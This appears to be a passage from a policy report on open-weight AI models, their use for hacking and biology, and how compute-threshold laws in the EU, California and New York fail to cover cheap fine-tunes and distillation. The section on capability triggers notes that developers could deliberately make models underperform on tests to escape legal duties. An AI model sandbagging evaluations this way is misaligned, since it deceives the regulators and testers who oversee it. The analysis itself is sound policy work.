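There is less evidence of malicious use for open models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that by June 2026, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is the closest to a confirmed case, but an agent is software around a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model,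 so the attack may not have used an open model.

The imbalance in the evidence may reflect which misuse can be observed more than which models malicious actors use. Anthropic can read what its customers send to Claude, and it publishes reports about the worst of them. When a gang runs a model on its own server, no outsider can read its prompts. The gang's victims see the attack but may never learn whether it involved AI, let alone which model.

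Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that this privacy makes open models more useful to criminals than better closed ones. Criminal groups mostly aren't held back by one task, in Saxe's view, but a private assistant could speed up many tasks at once. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, is less alarmed. Attackers clearly use AI to write phishing messages, copy websites and carry out some operations, but Sanabria has seen little sign that they commonly use it to find unknown flaws. Exploiting old flaws that organisations never fixed still works well enough, and most criminals, who want easy money, will do harder work only when they have to.

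These views are compatible because the tests concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws, which many criminals don't need to do. Those criminals want help with ordinary work that weaker models could already handle.

Lack of skill has become less of an obstacle. The security company Forescout reports that 93% of models failed to develop exploits in its tests a year earlier, and that half now succeed. Kimi K2.5, an open model, was one of the two best and did not need elaborate prompting. Forescout has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells protection against such attacks, but its result is consistent with those of AISI and Epoch AI.

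In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stated that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert still saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April.

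Then, in one week in late October, so many critical flaws emerged in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and to having chosen the word "fine" badly. These events don't show whether the argument is right, because defenders who search their own code with AI also produce a wave of newly disclosed flaws, and hackers were stealing fortunes from cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed.

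### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has no such record of incidents, so more of the evidence has to come from experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), probably the best controlled trial, randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

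Only 5.2% of the novices with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even that could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling.

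This fits the gpt-oss study, where the trained model did very well on written questions but was worse than experts at finding problems in a protocol. Practice is much of what a beginner lacks in a laboratory. The participants also had a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and open models have since surpassed them on most general tests. Its result is reassuring about those models but doesn't tell us much about the ones people can download now. I would put more weight on the trial if somebody repeated it every year.

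### What defenders can do with the time

Pilz and colleagues wanted governments and developers to prepare for dangerous abilities before they spread beyond the leading AI developers. For hacking, AISI treats the time open models take to catch up with closed ones as this preparation time.

Anthropic tried to use this interval by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits Mozilla's improved techniques for directing the models and filtering their output.

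The head start lasted a little under five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's security index, with 160 points to 165, and by October the best closed models had reached 171. Defenders want to know when an open model will match those, but they can't work that out from the past lag. AISI says its figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

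Almost every organisation other than a browser maker would find five months a short time in which to patch its software. Experts who spoke to Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect attackers to automate their work before defenders see gains from AI, leaving a gap over the next two to three years. Dream's head of research saw one attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then aim it at government customers. Many organisations take longer than that to approve an update.

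The Firefox experiments also show that every flaw defenders fix in public gives attackers a hint. A head start may produce thousands of fixes, but they protect only the people who install them in time. Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes under two days to develop.

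Open models help defenders as well. Closed models can refuse legitimate security work because a request to test a system looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues such tools should also be available to small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software, not only to a few companies' chosen partners. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

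Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's argument is stronger in the short run, because a defence spreads only as fast as organisations adopt it, and the slowest adopters are often the ones criminals target.

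*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks is enough time for two Firefox updates, but a hospital would need far longer to patch its systems, and it would have to know which ones to fix first.

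## Laws that regulate AI by training compute

Nobody can take back a model once it is published, so several governments have placed duties on developers that begin before release. The European Union, California and New York decide which developers to cover mainly by how much compute they use to train a model, and all three set thresholds far above what a hobbyist could afford. This is a serious flaw if the laws are meant to cover people who improve existing models cheaply, but it matters much less if they are meant to cover the companies that developed those models.

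### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights from theft, and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

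The developer of a model above the threshold can try to overturn the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 but kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure is unchanged in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, and none of the 11 changes listed in the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concerns it. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained that the Commission's proposal did not raise the "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025).

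The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

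### When a modified model gets a new provider

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", the person or company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model might count as the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count them as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

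For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the line is

3 × 10²⁵ / 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP.

Fine-tuning s1 took 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two million times less. Even measured against its own, much smaller base model, s1 falls short by a factor of nearly 90,000. Other modifications come closer:

| Modification | Compute used, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|
| s1, from a 32B Qwen model | 0.0004% |
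| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32B Qwen model | 0.2% |
| R1's own training, from DeepSeek-V3 | 5% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5 | 570% |

The first two shares depend on an assumed figure for Qwen's pretraining, and the third compares costs. The one-third rule did not apply to DeepSeek, because it made both V3 and R1. But an outside company that had done the same training on V3's published weights would have stayed well below the threshold, even though the training produced one of the largest improvements anyone has made to an open model. A third of the original compute is therefore a poor test of whether a model's capabilities have changed significantly.

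The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that most people who fine-tune models should not take on a provider's duties. A fixed number of FLOP would have been stricter for people who modify large models, since fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that few modifications now exceed a third of the original model's training compute and describes the rule as forward-looking.

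Composer 2.5 shows why the Commission wanted such a rule. If the newsletter handyai is right that 85% of the model's compute went to Cursor's own training, and Epoch AI is right that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is

5.8 × 10²⁴ / 0.15 = 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cursor would then be the provider of a model trained with almost four times the EU threshold, although Kimi K2.5 was below it. The company might still argue that a programming model lacks the broad capabilities the Act is concerned with.

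The rule also seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the threshold. But the first company's model was below it, and the second company added only 22% as much compute as the first had used, so it isn't clear that either has to notify anyone.

The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change a model's risks. This implies that the original provider of a model already above the threshold should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its own risk assessment.

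### What counts as training compute

Under the guidelines, a developer adds up the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating any synthetic data that it keeps private. Discarded samples count, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute for all 100. Compute for failed experiments, safety tests and training the teacher model in distillation does not count.

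This last exclusion makes a large difference. R1 wrote about 4 billion tokens for DeepSeek's smaller models. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that took

2 × 37 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which belongs in a student model's total. Training R1 took more than 10,000 times as much, and none of that does. A company that copies a closed model can't even calculate the first part precisely, because it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has.

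Counting the compute used to train the teacher model would cause the opposite problem. Anyone who fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from GPT-5 would have to count all of GPT-5's training compute, and the law would presume that a university project had the capabilities of a frontier model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. That total counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. This seems to leave out somebody who adds a small fine-tune to another company's frontier model.

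Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The revenue test exempts start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of what an AI company can build. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and it spent $216 million on research and development compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined. About 12% of that spending, or $27 million, went to final training runs. At the rate implied by R1's published cost and Epoch AI's compute estimate, that buys about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of California's threshold for a single model, so Z.ai probably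 falls below the compute threshold as well. The estimate is rough and may not hold for Z.ai's latest models. Still, Z.ai may well be outside both tests, even though the hacking ability of its GLM-5.3 was close to that of the best closed models of that spring.

In the law's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and could require another law. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust which developers were covered. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so any change needs a new vote.

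New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended version she signed in March 2026 dropped this clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definitions as nearly identical to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report most critical incidents within 72 hours and exempts universities doing academic research.

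The deleted clause would not have covered cheap copies. At $2 per chip-hour, its $5 million threshold equals 2.5 million chip-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Training a model of V3's size on one pass through 1.5 trillion tokens, the most that Alibaba might have collected from Claude, would cost only about $500,000. The original Act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so the clause might have covered a large company that distils its own models, but not a start-up or hobbyist.

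Both state laws could disappear. Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

### Federal policy and China

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a compute threshold, requiring companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan et al.).

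An executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so whether it covers open-weight models isn't publicly clear.

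A voluntary American framework could apply to an American company such as Amazon before it publishes a model's weights. After publication, a forced withdrawal like Anthropic's would achieve little. The framework also has no obvious influence over Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish stronger open models than any American company.

According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 measures for generative AI cover both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Heim and Koessler report that an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

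### What the thresholds miss

The table compares rough estimates of training compute with the EU and California thresholds. The GPT-5 figure is especially speculative.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
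| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but it is below the EU threshold, while GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4 are above it. Both open models in the table are below the threshold, and other developers built on both.

It may not miss the latest ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after

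10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) = 16 trillion tokens.

Moonshot may well have used more than that, since the EU guidelines include an example of a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. If it did, Moonshot has the full set of EU duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk.

These totals exclude test-time compute unless the developer uses the answers for training. A company can run the same model for ten times as long on each question and sell a more capable service without moving any closer to a threshold. The same is true of better scaffolding. Under these laws, an enhancement that adds no training compute goes unnoticed until somebody tests the improved system.

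The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that it drops to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 needed only

10²⁵ / 6² = 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

two years later. Small developers may benefit less than this suggests, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many efficiency gains are larger at greater scale. But a fixed threshold clearly comes to stand for a higher level of capability over time. The Act tells the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

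The Commission could have reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, because dangerous capabilities then need less compute. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because the law's duties start to apply to smaller companies. At R1's published rate, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $15 million, which many companies could pay. CCIA's request for a higher threshold makes sense if the law should cover only the most advanced models, but very little sense if it should cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

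### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler give the best defence of thresholds. They argue that governments should use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and then use tests of those models to determine what precautions their developers must take. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Alternatives that track risk more closely are harder to measure, and most are unavailable until a model exists.

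Developers would also find the filter hard to cheat. A company can stay below a threshold by training with less compute, but it will usually get a weaker model. An outsider such as a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's methods.

In practice, though, governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups warn that the most demanding EU duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results itself.

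A compute threshold used as a first filter need not catch every fine-tuned model if it catches the developers who reach new capabilities first. Others usually reach the same capabilities some months later, and by then a government that has examined the leaders' models should know what to expect. People who improve models cheaply also need a base model to start from. If the developers of strong base models have to test them and fix the problems they find, that one rule affects thousands of later versions that no regulator could inspect separately.

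The first half of this argument is well supported. The companies with the most compute have usually been the first to reach new capabilities, and their models are far above the EU threshold. The second half is weaker, because outsiders modify open models, and R1 and Kimi K2.5 fell below the threshold. Testing GPT-5 could warn governments about capabilities that open models would soon have, but it did not make Kimi K2.5 safer.

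Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pretraining compute. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and at most about 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of, and they thought it impractical to recalculate the total after every fine-tune. Their advice is now outdated. The EU and California were right to count both pretraining and later training, because a rule that counted only pretraining would put Composer 2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, although most of its compute came later.

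None of these laws could directly constrain criminals, whatever the threshold. The AI Act applies to people who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a gang that fine-tunes one for its own use. Even if the gang had to notify the Commission, it wouldn't. Ordinary criminal law already covers what the gang does with the model, so an AI law can only help before that point, by regulating the companies that develop or host models the gang might use.

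### A lower threshold

One repair is to build the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended into the threshold itself. If enhancements can add as much as five times the training compute would, a government worried about models at 10²⁵ FLOP should begin at

10²⁵ / 5 = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This would cover R1 and Kimi K2.5, and therefore the medium-sized companies that publish many of the best weights. It still wouldn't make a start-up or hobbyist responsible for a cheap fine-tune. It also wouldn't cover s1's base model, if training that model took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as assumed earlier.

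A twentyfold buffer, to cover the upper end of the range that Heim and Koessler cite, would put the threshold at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too low. The European Commission lists a language model with only 1 billion parameters whose training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. With the lower threshold, its developer would have the same duties as OpenAI, and the Commission's 36 evaluators would have far more models to consider.

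The size of the buffer is also somewhat arbitrary. Davidson and colleagues measured gains on particular tests, so a factor of five may be too large for some capabilities and too small for others. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, efficiency gains alone would use up a fivefold buffer in about 11 months. A government that adopted the buffer would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would extend the law to companies with less money to spend on compliance.

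### Testing enhanced models

A developer can measure how much enhancements add to a model's capabilities by applying the best ones and testing the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing the weights. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, which could reasonably include fine-tuning, tools and long reasoning.

This fix makes large developers do the testing, and they have the staff and chips for it. It also indirectly covers everyone who might later modify the model, because the test is meant to show what they could achieve. But the testing is expensive. Epoch AI's Firefox experiments alone cost over $100,000, and a small company that had to repeat such work for every release might stop publishing models.

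Tests also go out of date when somebody invents a better technique. Any developer can then test its model again and, if the model is closed, add safeguards, but a developer that has published the weights can do little about a bad result. The first test of an open model therefore needs a margin for techniques that don't exist yet, and no one knows how large that margin should be.

### Capability triggers

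A capability trigger would impose duties when a model passes a specified test, such as taking over a browser without help, however little compute its training used. It is the only fix discussed here that applies directly to a distilled model, or one improved with little compute, as soon as it becomes dangerous.

The AI Act already regulates partly by capability, since it covers any model with capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. But the European Commission reads this as a moving standard rather than a fixed level of capability. An open model that always trails the leading models by six months might never meet it, even if it can do everything that worried governments about the previous year's leading model. To cover such models, the law would have to use a fixed list of dangerous abilities as its trigger.

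Someone would also have to decide which models to test. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. If each of the Commission's 36 evaluators tested one model every working day, testing them all would take about 25 years. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining capability tests with a compute threshold. Regulators could also select models that have many downloads, or that score surprisingly high for their size on an outside test.

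Developers that want to avoid a legal duty would have an incentive to score badly on tests by using a weak prompt, a short token limit or a poor scaffold, although those that want to claim parity with the frontier would gain from a generous test. Independent testers could correct for this if they had enough access and staff.

### Rules for companies

A government can also regulate every company above a certain size, with duties that cover everything the company does with AI, including post-training, unreleased models and long reasoning. Regulators would oversee only a few dozen companies, and nobody would need to argue about which FLOP to count. California and New York partly take this approach. Their revenue tests add duties, but only for companies that already have a model above the compute threshold.

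Research spending would be a better test than revenue because it would include Z.ai and MiniMax, which spend heavily on compute before they have many customers. New York's original law used compute spending, but only on frontier models. A rule based on a company's total compute spending would cover large AI companies even if no single model passed a threshold.

Laws that regulate AI by training compute deliberately exempt academic groups, hobbyists and most start-ups. The laws' main cost falls on medium-sized companies, which would have to hire lawyers and testers while competing with much richer rivals. A developer with no offices or customers in a country can ignore that country's rules and still publish its model weights online.

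### Duties before publishing weights

For open models, the last useful time to intervene is just before publication. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer opens a model only as far as a risk assessment supports. A model with modest capabilities could be released openly, while a more dangerous one might go first to selected researchers or remain behind a paid service.

This would reach the start-ups, hobbyists and criminals who depend on published weights, without anyone having to find them. It would also put the duty on the developer, who is best able to act because it can still remove dangerous training data or delay the release. Restrictive licences are a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

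The rule would also make honest users wait. Small security teams would get new defensive tools later, and academics who study the inner workings of models might never get access to the strongest models. The rule would also fail if it applied only in some countries. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar model after very little testing. If only the EU and the United States imposed such duties, people would download Chinese models instead, as many already do. An agreement that included China would be far more valuable than a stricter rule without it.

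### Monitoring use

Finally, governments could require companies that run models to monitor them for misuse, as Anthropic already does with Claude. The law could also cover businesses that host open models for paying customers. Monitoring would work whether a model was improved by scaffolding, long reasoning or cheap fine-tuning, since the company sees customers' requests. Criminals who rent access would risk losing their accounts.

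It would not reach anyone who runs a model privately. A small model can run on a gaming card, which leaves no record with any cloud provider. The largest open models need several servers, which most people would have to rent, so a cloud company could at least check who its customers are. But those customers may be hard to distinguish from others, because an exploit that takes $1,000 of computing to develop uses about 500 chip-hours at $2 each, which is an ordinary job for a data centre.

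Monitoring also affects the most people who have done nothing wrong. Companies would read or automatically scan the private requests of millions of customers, and security researchers would be among the first to trigger false alarms. Some customers would move to private servers to avoid this, and criminals with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do the same.
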